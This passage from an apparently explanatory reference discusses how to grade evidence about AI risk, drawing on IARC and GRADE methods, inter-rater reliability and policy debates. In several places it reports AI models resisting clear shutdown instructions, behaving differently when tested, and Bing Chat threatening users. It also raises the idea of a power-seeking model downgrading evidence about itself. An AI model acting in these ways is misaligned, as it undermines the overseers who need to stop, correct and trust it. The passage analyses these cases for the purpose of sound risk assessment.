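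Both agencies used the same studies of people but different sets of animal studies. IARC uses only public data, so it relied on seven, while the Europeans had five more from unpublished company reports. Tarazona and colleagues describe the larger set as mostly negative. However, Portier and colleagues found that some of the extra studies also reported more tumours at higher doses, and they object that outsiders can't check confidential reports. An assessor of AI risk must likewise choose between missing the evidence in unpublished evaluations and trusting the company that produced them.

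How IARC and the Europeans weighed each stream of evidence seems to have mattered most, particularly for the animal studies. In one study, 4 of 50 male mice on the highest dose developed a cancer of the blood vessels, while none did in the three other groups of 50. If the dose made no difference, the chance that all four tumours would fall in the highest-dose group is about 0.4%. Comparing that group with the undosed mice alone raises the figure to about 6%, just above the usual 5% cut-off. IARC relied on the trend across all the groups, while the Europeans counted the lack of a significant difference between pairs of groups against that trend.

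The trend test uses more of the data, so it seems unwise to dismiss a trend just because the other test was not significant. Requiring both tests to be significant also makes it easier to miss a real effect. But the Europeans had better reasons for doubt. With so many studies and types of tumour, some trends will appear by chance, and another study of the same strain of mice found none of these tumours at nearly five times the dose. The kidney tumour trends appeared only in mice given more than four times the recommended maximum dose. Tarazona and colleagues argue that general toxicity could have caused those tumours, but Portier and colleagues reply that the European report recorded no serious toxicity at the highest doses.

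The agencies also weighed the human studies differently. IARC relied on studies that compared people who had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer, with people who didn't. The Europeans gave more weight to a study that followed farmers and others who used pesticides over time. It estimated the relative risk at 1.1, with an interval from 0.7 to 1.9, which includes both no effect and nearly a doubling of the risk. Portier and colleagues add that the study included only 92 cases and that half the participants had been followed for less than seven years, which is probably too short for many cancers to appear.

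A disagreement about mice can also affect how experts judge the evidence on people. According to Tarazona and colleagues, IARC found the link with lymphoma plausible partly because of the animal and mechanistic evidence, while the European assessors had rejected that evidence and found the link implausible. If so, the animal evidence counted twice, once in its own stream and again in the human one. Grading the streams separately doesn't prevent this if experts already know the results from the other streams.

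Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that the European Chemicals Agency reviewed a new study and still holds that glyphosate doesn't warrant classification as a carcinogen. In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, which the Center for Biological Diversity welcomed in *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Health Nerd (2026) replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the analyses contain no new data. If that is right, they shouldn't count as three new findings.

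### Counting independent findings

Bayes' rule shows how much it matters whether findings are independent. It uses odds, so a 20% probability becomes odds of 1 to 4. A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. For two findings,

final odds = starting odds × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

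Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, and each of two findings is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The final odds depend on how much the second finding adds to the first.

| Second finding | Its ratio, given the first | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Overlaps with the first | 1.5 | 9 to 8 | 53% |
| Only repeats the first | 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

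The error grows quickly with the number of repeats. Suppose ten laboratories run the same benchmark, and a fault in its scoring would give them all the same wrong answer. Someone who treats their results as independent will multiply the odds by three ten times and conclude that the claim is more than 99.9% likely to be true. If nine of the results only repeat the first, the probability is still 43%.

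Findings about AI can share several things:

- **A model.** Ten studies of Claude Fable 5 may be good evidence about that model, but they say much less about leading models in general.
- **A benchmark.** Leaked answers or unclear instructions can affect every study that uses it.
- **A laboratory.** The same team may reuse its code and its way of labelling transcripts, and have the same reasons to publish one result and not another.

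Dependence between results can also make evidence stronger. If a model obeys an order when it knows it is being tested and disobeys the same order when it doesn't know this, the two results together are evidence that it behaves differently in tests, which neither result would show alone.

The main difficulty is choosing the ratios. In the example with two independent findings, a ratio of 2 for each gives a probability of 50%, while a ratio of 5 gives 86%. For most AI studies, nobody can say with much confidence which ratio is closer to the truth. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how much a repeat adds to the evidence than for producing a final probability.

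### A set of rules for AI risk

The rules below are this reference's own design, and nobody has tested them. They combine IARC's separate evidence streams and fixed table with EFSA's attention to relevance and dependence. The four streams are experiments on people, model evaluations, incidents (including companies' records of ordinary use), and evidence about mechanisms.

1. State the claim and choose the stream that bears on it most directly. For the biology claim, this is experiments on people. For a claim about ordinary use, it is incidents and records.
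2. Grade each stream on what it shows in its own setting. It is **strong** if at least two teams using different tests support the claim and neither chance nor bias is a likely explanation. It is **limited** if the results support the claim but chance or bias could explain them. It is **inadequate** if evidence is missing, very poor or too contradictory to interpret. For an existence claim, one well-documented case that outsiders can check is enough for "strong".
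3. Count several findings as one if a fault they share could explain them all, and don't use the same finding in two streams.
4. Combine the grades using the table below.
5. If any stream provides strong evidence against the claim, explain the conflict or split the claim before giving a grade.
6. Depart from the table only with a written reason.

| Direct stream | Other streams | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
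| Strong | Any | Well supported |
| Limited | At least one strong | Partly supported |
| Limited | None strong | Weakly supported |
| Inadequate | At least one strong | Weakly supported |
| Inadequate | None strong | Unresolved |

The grades avoid the word "probable" because readers could mistake it for a probability. Under the table's rules, a good theory or a good laboratory test cannot make up for a lack of direct evidence. Before the CAST trial, doctors relied on theory in place of direct evidence for the heart drugs.

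The shutdown claim gets very different grades depending on whether it is about the behavior occurring at all or occurring in ordinary use. The claim about ordinary use needs a threshold, and the 1% in the table is arbitrary.

| Stream | Leading models sometimes carry on after a clear, genuine instruction to stop | In ordinary use, they do so at least 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on people | Not needed | Inadequate |
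| Model evaluations | **Strong (direct stream)** | Limited |
| Incidents and records | Not needed | **Inadequate (direct stream)** |
| Mechanism | Not needed | Limited |
| **Overall grade** | **Well supported** | **Unresolved** |

The tests by Biyani and colleagues are enough to show that resistance exists, if outsiders can check a few transcripts. One team ran all the tests, so a labelling mistake could affect many results, but a few clear cases would establish the claim. Schlatter's team used different tasks and also found resistance in some models that it had told to comply. In a later Google DeepMind experiment, clearer instructions removed the resistance, but this isn't strong evidence against the claim because the experiment covered only three models and one kind of task.

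Model evaluations are limited evidence of how often agents fail to stop when told to in ordinary use, because the rate depends so much on the set-up. Incident databases can't supply a rate because they don't record how many times people told an agent to stop. Training rewards models for finishing tasks, which is a plausible mechanism, but nobody has shown how strong its effect is in ordinary use.

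Company logs could change this grade. Suppose outside auditors took a random sample of 10,000 genuine stop requests from one company and found that its agents kept working after 150 of them. The rate would be 1.5%, with an interval from about 1.3% to 1.7%, which is above the threshold. The direct stream would then be graded limited, and the claim weakly supported. If a second team found a similar rate at another company, the claim would become well supported.

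The power-seeking claim would also be unresolved, because it has no direct evidence and none of its evidence streams is strong. An unresolved claim may still be likely, just as a substance in IARC's Group 3 may still be unsafe.

### Whether the method hides the judgment

Critics say that "weight of evidence" is often just a label for unstated judgment. *Weighing Complex Evidence in a Democratic Society* (Douglas, 2012) cites literature reviews that found that people who use the phrase usually don't describe a clear method. Hardy and colleagues concede that EFSA's experts mostly haven't explained how they weigh evidence informally.

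One approach is to set fixed rules for combining evidence, as IARC does. Douglas objects that strict rules become outdated as science changes, while flexible ones bring back the judgment they were meant to limit. Another approach is to combine the evidence numerically, which Hardy and colleagues recommend where practical. But someone still has to choose the model and its inputs, and Douglas points out that most outsiders can't see or check those choices. A panel of experts has a similar problem, because the result may depend on who is on it, and a vote or an average doesn't show anyone's reasons.

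Douglas proposes comparing rival explanations of all the evidence. Assessors discard any explanation that contradicts itself, leaves conflicting results unexplained or makes no new predictions. They then prefer explanations that have predicted something correctly or that account for many different kinds of evidence. They must also apply criticisms consistently. If they dismiss a company's finding of danger because the test was unrealistic, they can't accept the company's finding of safety from the same test.

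Douglas's method works well for explaining why models disobey a shutdown. The rival explanations are self-preservation and persistence with a task, and models' strong resistance to plain requests to stop work favours persistence. The method explains the results better than a table of grades does, but it doesn't produce a grade that a minister could compare across risks. An assessor can use it to resolve conflicts between streams of evidence and still use fixed rules for the overall grade.

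*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into three parts: a claim, the evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For instance, a developer might claim that its agent almost always stops when told to, and offer 3,000 tests without a failure as evidence. The argument would have to include the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Writing this assumption down lets a reviewer challenge it. The developer also has to revisit the argument when the model changes, which can happen without notice if another company supplies the model. Because a safety case is written to show that a system is safe enough, a reviewer should also try to build the best case against that conclusion from the same evidence.

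## Whether different graders reach the same grade

A reviewer who argues against a developer's claim may well grade the evidence differently from the developer. Two reviewers with no stake in the claim can also differ, even when they read the same studies and use the same scale. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different graders give the same evidence the same grade. When it is low, a published grade depends heavily on who graded the evidence.

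### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of claims on which two graders agree, but it can be misleading. Suppose two graders each rate the evidence as weak for 80 of 100 claims and strong for the other 20, and they agree on 70 of the claims.

| | Second grader: weak | Second grader: strong |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader: weak** | 65 | 15 |
| **First grader: strong** | 15 | 5 |

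If both had handed out the same labels at random, they would have agreed on "weak" for 64% of the claims (0.8 × 0.8) and on "strong" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone therefore gives 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders achieved:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The two graders agreed on 70% of claims, but the second confirmed only five of the 20 that the first called strong, one more than guessing would have.

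Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. Weighted kappa suits ordered grades better because it counts "high" against "moderate" as a smaller disagreement than "high" against "very low". With squared weights, a common choice, a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats grades as numbers and estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between the claims. An ICC of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation comes from those differences and 40% from the graders. Averaging several graders raises the figure because their quirks partly cancel out. When 15 trained raters scored 64 invented intelligence reports against the American analytic standards, the ICC was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for an average of three and 0.90 for all fifteen.

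Some studies use Gwet's AC1, which is calculated with a much lower estimate of chance agreement than kappa is when most answers fall into one category. For the 100 claims above, that estimate is 32%, which gives an AC1 of 0.56. A reader who compares one study's kappa with another's AC1 could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

### Results from medicine and intelligence

The most encouraging result for GRADE comes from *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013). Ten students and 15 members of the GRADE working group each rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. For two raters, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. With four raters it reached about 0.8.

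The increases match the standard formula for averages almost exactly, so the figures of 0.66 and 0.72 probably describe the average of two people's ratings. If so, the formula gives about 0.5 for one person. The raters had also already thought about the evidence once before they used GRADE, which may explain some of the improvement. Several of the paper's authors, including Guyatt, helped to develop GRADE.

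*Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2012) tested a similar scheme from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) and found much lower agreement. Twenty-two experienced reviewers graded ten bodies of evidence on antidepressants and arthritis drugs. Their agreement on the overall grade was only 0.20, measured by AC1, though they agreed much more on some of the separate domains.

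| Domain | Randomised trials | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Directness | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The two studies graded different kinds of evidence, which probably explains much of the gap in agreement between them. Mustafa's raters graded quantitative syntheses, in which the results were already combined. Only one of Berkman's ten exercises included a meta-analysis, and agreement on that one was substantial. AHRQ also let reviewers choose how to combine the domains into a grade.

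Reviewers also have trouble agreeing on single trials. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022), four raters applied the tool to 80 results from 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials, their kappa for the overall judgment was −0.15. They then wrote instructions for answering each of the tool's questions for this treatment and disease. Kappa was then 0.11 on the same five trials and 0.42 on the other eleven, and the average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The practice round and the instructions took about 40 hours. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

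Users of the Admiralty code can agree without conveying much information. In an American army exercise that Baker and colleagues reported in 1968, nearly nine in ten ratings paired a letter with the matching number, such as A1 or C3, and about three quarters were B2. If two officers rated the same reports and each gave B2 to three quarters of them at random, they would both choose B2 about 56% of the time. The matching pairs also suggest that the officers did not judge the source and the information separately, even though the code requires them to.

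Readers of the ratings disagree about what they mean. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 army captains how likely a report was to be true under each combination of letter and number. The captains ranked the combinations in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89, but one took "possibly true" on its own to mean a 40% chance and another took it to mean 80%. In later experiments, intelligence analysts judged the same ratings twice, and their two judgments agreed less when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1.

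Nobody appears to have published a test of whether graders agree on the strength of evidence about AI risk. That evidence looks more like what was graded in Berkman's exercises than in Mustafa's, since it mixes study designs and seldom includes a meta-analysis. A panel grading it now should expect poor agreement.

### Where graders diverge and what helps

Berkman and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement between graders to three situations: trials mixed with observational studies, one outcome measured in several ways, and results that seem to show no difference. The biology claim raises similar problems.

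Small disagreements about domains can add up to a large disagreement about the grade. In the GRADE example, a reasonable assessor could take off no levels or one for indirectness, and one or two for imprecision. If each grader tosses a coin for each choice, a quarter will reach moderate, half low and a quarter very low. Two graders will then give the same grade only 37.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25²), even though they agree on the other three domains. If the panel fixes the deduction for imprecision by deciding in advance which outcome counts, the rate of agreement rises to 50%.

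Written decision rules are meant to help graders reach the same grade, and they work best when they are specific to the topic. A general flow chart may not help. Samet reports that in a follow-up to the 1968 exercise, officers on an intelligence course differed from their school's answer on about half of the accuracy ratings, and a decision diagram brought no improvement. A panel grading claims about AI risk would need rules such as "take off one level if the newest model in the study is more than a year older than the models in the claim". The choice of a year is arbitrary, but using the same cutoff removes one source of disagreement between graders.

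In calibration exercises, graders rate a few practice cases and compare their reasons, which shows where a rule is unclear. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, which studied the American intelligence standards, found that training can substantially improve raters' agreement with each other and with expert judgments.

Discussion only slightly improves agreement between different groups of graders. Berkman's reviewers worked in pairs and reconciled their grades after rating alone, which raised agreement between pairs only from 0.20 to 0.24. Mustafa and colleagues found no gain from consensus ratings. Two people who discuss a grade will end up agreeing with each other, but another pair may settle on a different one. Graders should therefore record their own ratings before any discussion, as the IPCC's guidance also suggests, and the panel should keep those ratings. If three members said "low" and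 three said "high", a published consensus of "moderate" hides their disagreement, which is more useful to know than the consensus.

Written reasons show whether graders disagree about the facts, the rules or the claim itself, but they don't make the graders agree. Experience doesn't guarantee agreement either. Berkman's more experienced reviewers tended to agree more on the domains but less on the overall grade.

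### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement among graders doesn't show that their grades are correct, since they could agree perfectly by rating everything "low". They can also share a mistake, as most cardiologists did about the heart drugs later tested in the CAST trial. A bad decision rule can make this worse by leading everyone to the same wrong grade.

A better test of a scheme is whether findings with high grades hold up more often than findings with low ones. In 2016 Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tried this with the American version of GRADE. They took results graded high in Cochrane reviews, gave reviewers only part of the evidence, and checked whether the estimate from that part matched the full result. Estimates with high grades held up less often than people expected, those with low grades held up more often, and the grades did poorly at separating estimates that held up from those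 that didn't. GRADE may do better when other people use it, but it isn't safe to assume that a "high" grade has a known success rate.

For AI, a fair test needs dated claims, because a different result with newer tools doesn't show that the earlier finding was wrong.

### Automated grading

Software applies a rule the same way every time, so it could remove some of the disagreement. The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version based on decision rules, with people overseeing the result. The team is still evaluating the rules, has not yet sought the group's formal approval, and plans to add generative AI later. The paper's abstract gives no figures for agreement.

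Other rule-based tools do have agreement figures. *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* (Kamso, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) found that the automated grade matched the reviewers' consensus in 96% of comparisons with several studies and in all 292 with only one study. But the reviewers saw the suggested grade before giving their own, and people had already rated each study for indirectness. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) is a harder test, because it compared a tool's grades with those in 115 published Cochrane reviews. The grades matched 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44.

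Language models did worse at judging bias. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models from early 2025 with published human judgments. Kappa was between 0.27 and 0.39 on 100 trials with the older Cochrane tool, and between 0.06 and 0.13 on another 100 with RoB 2. When the models repeated the RoB 2 assessments, agreement between their first and second attempts was only 0.34 to 0.52.

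Those models are now well out of date, but better ones might not score much higher on this test. Agreement among trained people using RoB 2 is typically only 0.15 to 0.20, according to Nyrhi and colleagues, and no model can closely match judgments that noisy. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors in Evaluating STROBE* (2026) used newer models, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to check how well papers report their methods. They agreed completely with people on standard formatting but still agreed less on complex items.

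*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists choices that a person still has to make and check, including the question, the threshold, and how much high-risk evidence is too much. Most of the disagreement over the biology claim comes from choices like these. Flemyng (2025) says reviewers should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, including GRADE ratings, and show that the tool is sound.

Two AI agents can grade the evidence separately and call in an expert when their grades differ, as *GUIDE* (2026) does for medical guidelines. This catches random errors, but if both agents run on the same model, they may make the same mistake, in which case no expert would review it.

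A model that grades its own developer's system card has a conflict of interest, and it may favour the developer or overcorrect. An assessor can check for this by submitting the card twice, with the developer's name changed in the second copy, and comparing the grades. Models' training data also includes a great deal of argument about AI risk, so a model's grade may partly repeat the prevailing opinion. Counting the grade as an independent view would then count that opinion twice.

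AI grades are hardest to rely on for the claim about AI power-seeking. A model that sought power would have a reason to grade the evidence as weak, but an honest model might give the same grade because the evidence is weak. A panel grading this claim could use AI to find studies and check arithmetic, but people should assign the grade.

### A reliability test for an AI panel

A panel could measure its reliability before it publishes any grades. Nobody has run the following design, and its numbers are a starting point.

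The panel picks 48 claims about AI risk, 12 each about existence, frequency, causes and forecasts. It should include some claims with clearly good evidence and some with hardly any, because no measure of agreement works well when every claim deserves the same grade. A librarian or researcher who won't be grading assembles a fixed file of studies for each claim, so that differences in what graders find aren't mistaken for differences in judgment.

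Twelve graders take part, drawn from AI companies, universities, government and medical research. The panel splits them at random into two groups of six, with a similar mix of backgrounds in each. One group gets only the definitions of the four grades. The other also gets written decision rules and practises on six extra claims. Everyone grades all 48 claims alone, in a different random order, and records a rating for each domain, an overall grade and a reason. A month later they grade eight of the claims again to check how consistent each person's grades are.

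At 90 minutes per claim, the main round takes each grader 72 hours, or 864 hours in all. If the true ICC in a group is 0.5, having six graders grade 48 claims will give an estimate within about 0.13 of it. That is precise enough to detect an improvement as large as the one Mustafa and colleagues found, but it might not be enough to detect a small one. Adding claims would improve the estimate more than adding graders would.

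Afterwards, the graders in each group form three pairs and discuss the claims they graded differently. The panel can then check whether the pairs agree with one another more than the individuals did. AI models can grade the same files, as long as the panel reports the models' results separately.

The ICC for a single grader shows how many independent grades the panel needs to average for each claim. If it wants the average to reach 0.75, the numbers are:

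| ICC for one grader | Graders needed per claim |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12 |
| 0.35 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 2 |

If the answer is 12, the panel would do better to rewrite its rules and test them again on new claims. The results for each domain and type of claim will show which rules to start with. The panel should also keep the grades and check in two years whether, among the claims that new studies have tested, those it graded "high" held up more often than those it graded "low".

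## What goes wrong when a grading scheme is applied mechanically

Written rules help graders agree, but a panel can follow them perfectly and still mislead its readers. The table is only an illustration of what happens when an assessor applies three schemes to the four example claims without asking whether each rule suits the material. For the Admiralty code, the source is whoever produced the main study or argument behind the claim.

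| Claim | GRADE | IPCC matrix | Admiralty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | High or very low: the tests have no comparison group, so the grade depends on whether an exception written for medical harms covers software | Very high confidence: robust evidence, high agreement | F1: the testers have no established record, but a second team also found resistance |
| Biology | Low: one level off for older models, one for the small number of successes | Low confidence: limited evidence, medium agreement | F3: no established record, and the laboratory trial did not confirm a plausible claim |
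| Jobs | Low or very low: observational records start at low, and education may explain part of the gap | Low confidence: medium evidence, low agreement about the cause | B3: established economists, but other researchers dispute the cause |
| Power-seeking | Very low: nobody can observe the systems | No confidence level: limited evidence, low agreement | F6: nobody has a record of forecasting such systems, and nobody can check the claim yet |

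The first GRADE cell is the oddest, because an assessor who reads the medical exception too literally could give the best-supported claim in the table the lowest grade. The last Admiralty cell is also odd. The argument for power-seeking gets F6, the same rating as the rumour that AI had nearly settled P versus NP, even though researchers have examined the argument's five premises for years and the rumour had no argument behind it.

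### When everything lands at the bottom

The power-seeking claim gets "very low" under GRADE because nobody can observe the future systems it describes. An invented forecast that future systems will take revenge for how people treated earlier ones gets the same grade for the same reason. Yet researchers have tested several steps of the argument for the first claim on today's models, and none for the second. If a panel publishes only the grades, its readers can't see this difference.

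The same bunching can happen with ordinary engineering claims. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, which means sending each piece of work to only some parts of a model, or to one of several models or agents. They used an adapted version of GRADE to rate eight main findings. One was rated moderate, three low and four very low, and every claim that compared the performance of different methods was rated low or very low.

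One finding graded "low" is that studies of methods that combine several parts of a model report better quality more often than studies of the standard method, but report computing savings less often. It draws on 1,163 studies, and the quality result held up in every reanalysis, including one that excluded studies at high risk of bias. Another finding graded "low" is that two ways of delegating work among agents are growing fastest, which depends on a comparison with an earlier year, when there were only two studies of each.

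The "very low" group is just as mixed. One of its findings was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Another was a negative correlation between claims of better quality and claims of lower computing costs, which shrank from −0.54 to −0.13 when Mai and colleagues kept only studies from named journals and conferences. A third was that fixes for one kind of routing would work for another, which they inferred but did not test.

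The review's starting rule is also unclear. Its text starts comparative claims at low, but the caption of its grading table starts all ratings at high. The finding about combining parts of a model has at least two serious concerns, so it should end at low under the caption's rule and very low under the text's. The published grade is low. The table also lists the concerns behind each grade, and a reader can learn much more from those than from the grades.

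Medical rankings have no level for some of the evidence that forecasts depend on. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026) describes a test of which values, sources and kinds of evidence AI models prefer. It sorts evidence into ten types and matches five of them to medical levels, from systematic reviews at the top to expert judgment at the bottom. Causal reasoning, analogy and popular opinion are among the types with no level. Anyone who used this mapping as a grading scale would be unable to rank the theory of the greenhouse effect, which rests on causal reasoning, above a belief that is merely popular.

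Lee doesn't use the mapping that way, and even counts an extreme preference for systematic reviews as a warning sign. When models had to choose between two types of evidence, GPT-5 nano picked systematic reviews in 96.5% of the comparisons that included them, making it the only one of seven models above the 95% limit. A panel that wants AI graders should check for this preference, because a model that has it might apply a medical ranking even where it doesn't fit. The limit is provisional, though, and Lee concedes that nobody has yet validated the link between these forced choices and what a model writes freely.

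### How readers misuse grades

The most common mistake is to treat a low evidence grade as a sign of low risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the disaster has a 5% chance of happening this year, the safeguard saves $2.5 billion on average, so it is worth buying. If the chance is 1%, it saves only $0.5 billion on average, which is less than it costs. Weak evidence may be compatible with both figures, so a grade of "very low" is no reason to assume the chance is 1%.

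People can make the same mistake with a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. But nine flights without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

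Readers also apply sound findings about old models to new ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) states that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. It draws on evidence from before December 2025, so anyone who quotes that sentence a year later is applying it to different systems. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows by a factor of three to eight in a year. The claim may still be true of the newer systems, but it needs evidence about them.

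The last problem is that easily measured harms crowd out the others. Casper and colleagues compare two kinds of bias in language models. Openly hostile statements about a group of people are easy to spot, and developers can train models not to make them. The same models still describe people from different groups in subtly different terms, which is much harder to measure. A panel that ranked these harms by grade would put the hostile statements, which developers can already prevent, above the subtle bias that remains.

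Sometimes a company holds the missing evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became aggressive with some users and threatened them. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers couldn't learn from the incident.

Evidence about new technology also tends to get lower grades than evidence about old technology. In the routing review, 48% of the comparisons involving teams of agents, which included the fastest-growing methods, were at high risk of bias, against 38% of all comparisons. Readers who rely only on highly graded findings will therefore know most about designs the field is moving away from.

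### Should policy wait for better grades?

Casper and colleagues think demanding too much evidence before regulating AI leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also point out that industries have used such demands to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of climate policy later made a similar argument.

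The tobacco example is good evidence that companies can abuse a call for proof, but it doesn't show that grading was to blame. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smokers had roughly ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Under GRADE, an effect that large raises observational evidence by two levels, so a panel could have graded the evidence for the link as high. Strict grading would therefore have hurt the tobacco companies more than their critics. Climate change is the better example for Casper and colleagues, because the theory was strong well before the statistics were.

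*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI companies are now doing the same thing. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American regulations and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. The study doesn't cover private lobbying or research funding, which worry Casper and colleagues more. The research cited in the comments was split almost evenly between preprints and peer-reviewed work, so a regulator that ignored preprints on principle would discard about half of it.

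Casper and colleagues separate rules on what developers may do with their systems from rules on how they do it. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt rules such as registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

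The paper calls the cost of mistakenly requiring a company to register a model practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, but less so for all fifteen measures together. The paper responds that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, but this doesn't help small companies. A threshold based on training cost would exempt most of them, though it is a crude measure of danger.

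The case against acting on weak evidence is that a wrong policy does harm. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose main dangers would be familiar ones such as inequality. For instance, a licensing system that only a few giant companies could satisfy might increase inequality while guarding against a danger that never arrives. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which helps whichever view is right. Kapoor and colleagues have since founded a research organisation to collect evidence on AI's progress and effects.

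Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also worries about acting too soon. According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, he would start with transparency laws such as California's SB 53, then use what they reveal to write binding rules. He fears that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater". Transformer objects that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years, and governments rarely pass two rounds of legislation that quickly.

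Amodei therefore recommends a first step similar to the one Casper and colleagues recommend, although he has a commercial interest in avoiding strict rules and they suspect the industry's motives. The objection about time applies to both recommendations. It is strongest if the danger is close and a second law would take years. It is much weaker if a government writes the second step into the first law, to take effect if the reports reveal a specified level of danger.

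The two major reports on AI both describe this evidence dilemma, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns against acting too early as well as too late, while the United Nations panel spells out only the danger of acting too late. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Secretary-General António Guterres adds that the harm from waiting is growing. Someone who read only the panel's version could mistake the dilemma for an argument to act now.

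### The parachute argument

In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a mock systematic review in the BMJ to satirise excessive demands for evidence in medicine. They searched for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine take part in one.

The parachute joke is a fair criticism of anyone who accepts only randomised trials, but GRADE also accepts observational evidence. People who fall from aircraft without a parachute nearly always die, and people with a working one nearly always live. Under GRADE, that difference is easily large enough to raise the rating of the observational evidence from low to high.

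Another reply is that few treatments resemble parachutes. In 2018 Michael Hayes and colleagues looked for medical practices that other writers had compared with parachutes. Researchers had tested many of these in trials, and only a minority of those tested had shown a clear benefit. The heart drugs in the CAST trial would also once have seemed like parachutes.

In 2018, Robert Yeh and colleagues ran a trial of parachutes. Their 23 volunteers jumped from an aircraft parked on the ground with either a parachute or an empty backpack, and nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. A grader checking only for bias might have passed this trial, even though its indirectness makes the result useless for judging jumps from an aircraft in flight.

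Some AI tests have a milder version of that weakness. The shutdown tests had low stakes, so a model that always complied in them might not comply when more was at stake. The power-seeking claim also differs from the case for parachutes, because the effects of a fall are well known, while nobody has seen what far more capable systems do when they have the chance to gain power.

### The case for fixed rules

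If experienced people graded evidence without rules, their opinions could bias the grades. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two invented studies of the death penalty, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it didn't. Supporters and opponents each thought the study that agreed with them was the better research. The psychologists had varied which method went with which result, so the quality of the methods can't explain this.

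Graders of AI risk can easily do the same. For the biology claim, two debatable choices are enough to move the GRADE rating from moderate to very low. A worried assessor could settle on moderate and a relaxed one on very low, and both could give a respectable reason for every step. A rule chosen before anyone has seen the results prevents this, even if it is a little arbitrary.

If a panel may correct for biased evidence by giving a neglected risk a higher grade, somebody has to decide which risks are neglected. Campaigners will propose some, and so will companies, which could argue that the harm done by overregulation is hard to measure and therefore underrated. It seems better to keep the grading rules, fix the ones that fail, and deal with neglected risks when deciding what to study and what to do.

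### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it corrects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A different scale for each type of claim | Forecasts bunch at the bottom, and existence claims lose marks for lacking a control group | A grade for a forecast no longer compares directly with one for a causal claim |
| Recorded departures from the rules | A rule doesn't fit the case | Graders regain some room for bias |
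| A separate line for what is at stake | Readers take a low grade for a low risk | Anybody can write "extinction" |
| An expiry date on each grade | Readers apply an old finding to new models | Panels have to repeat their work |

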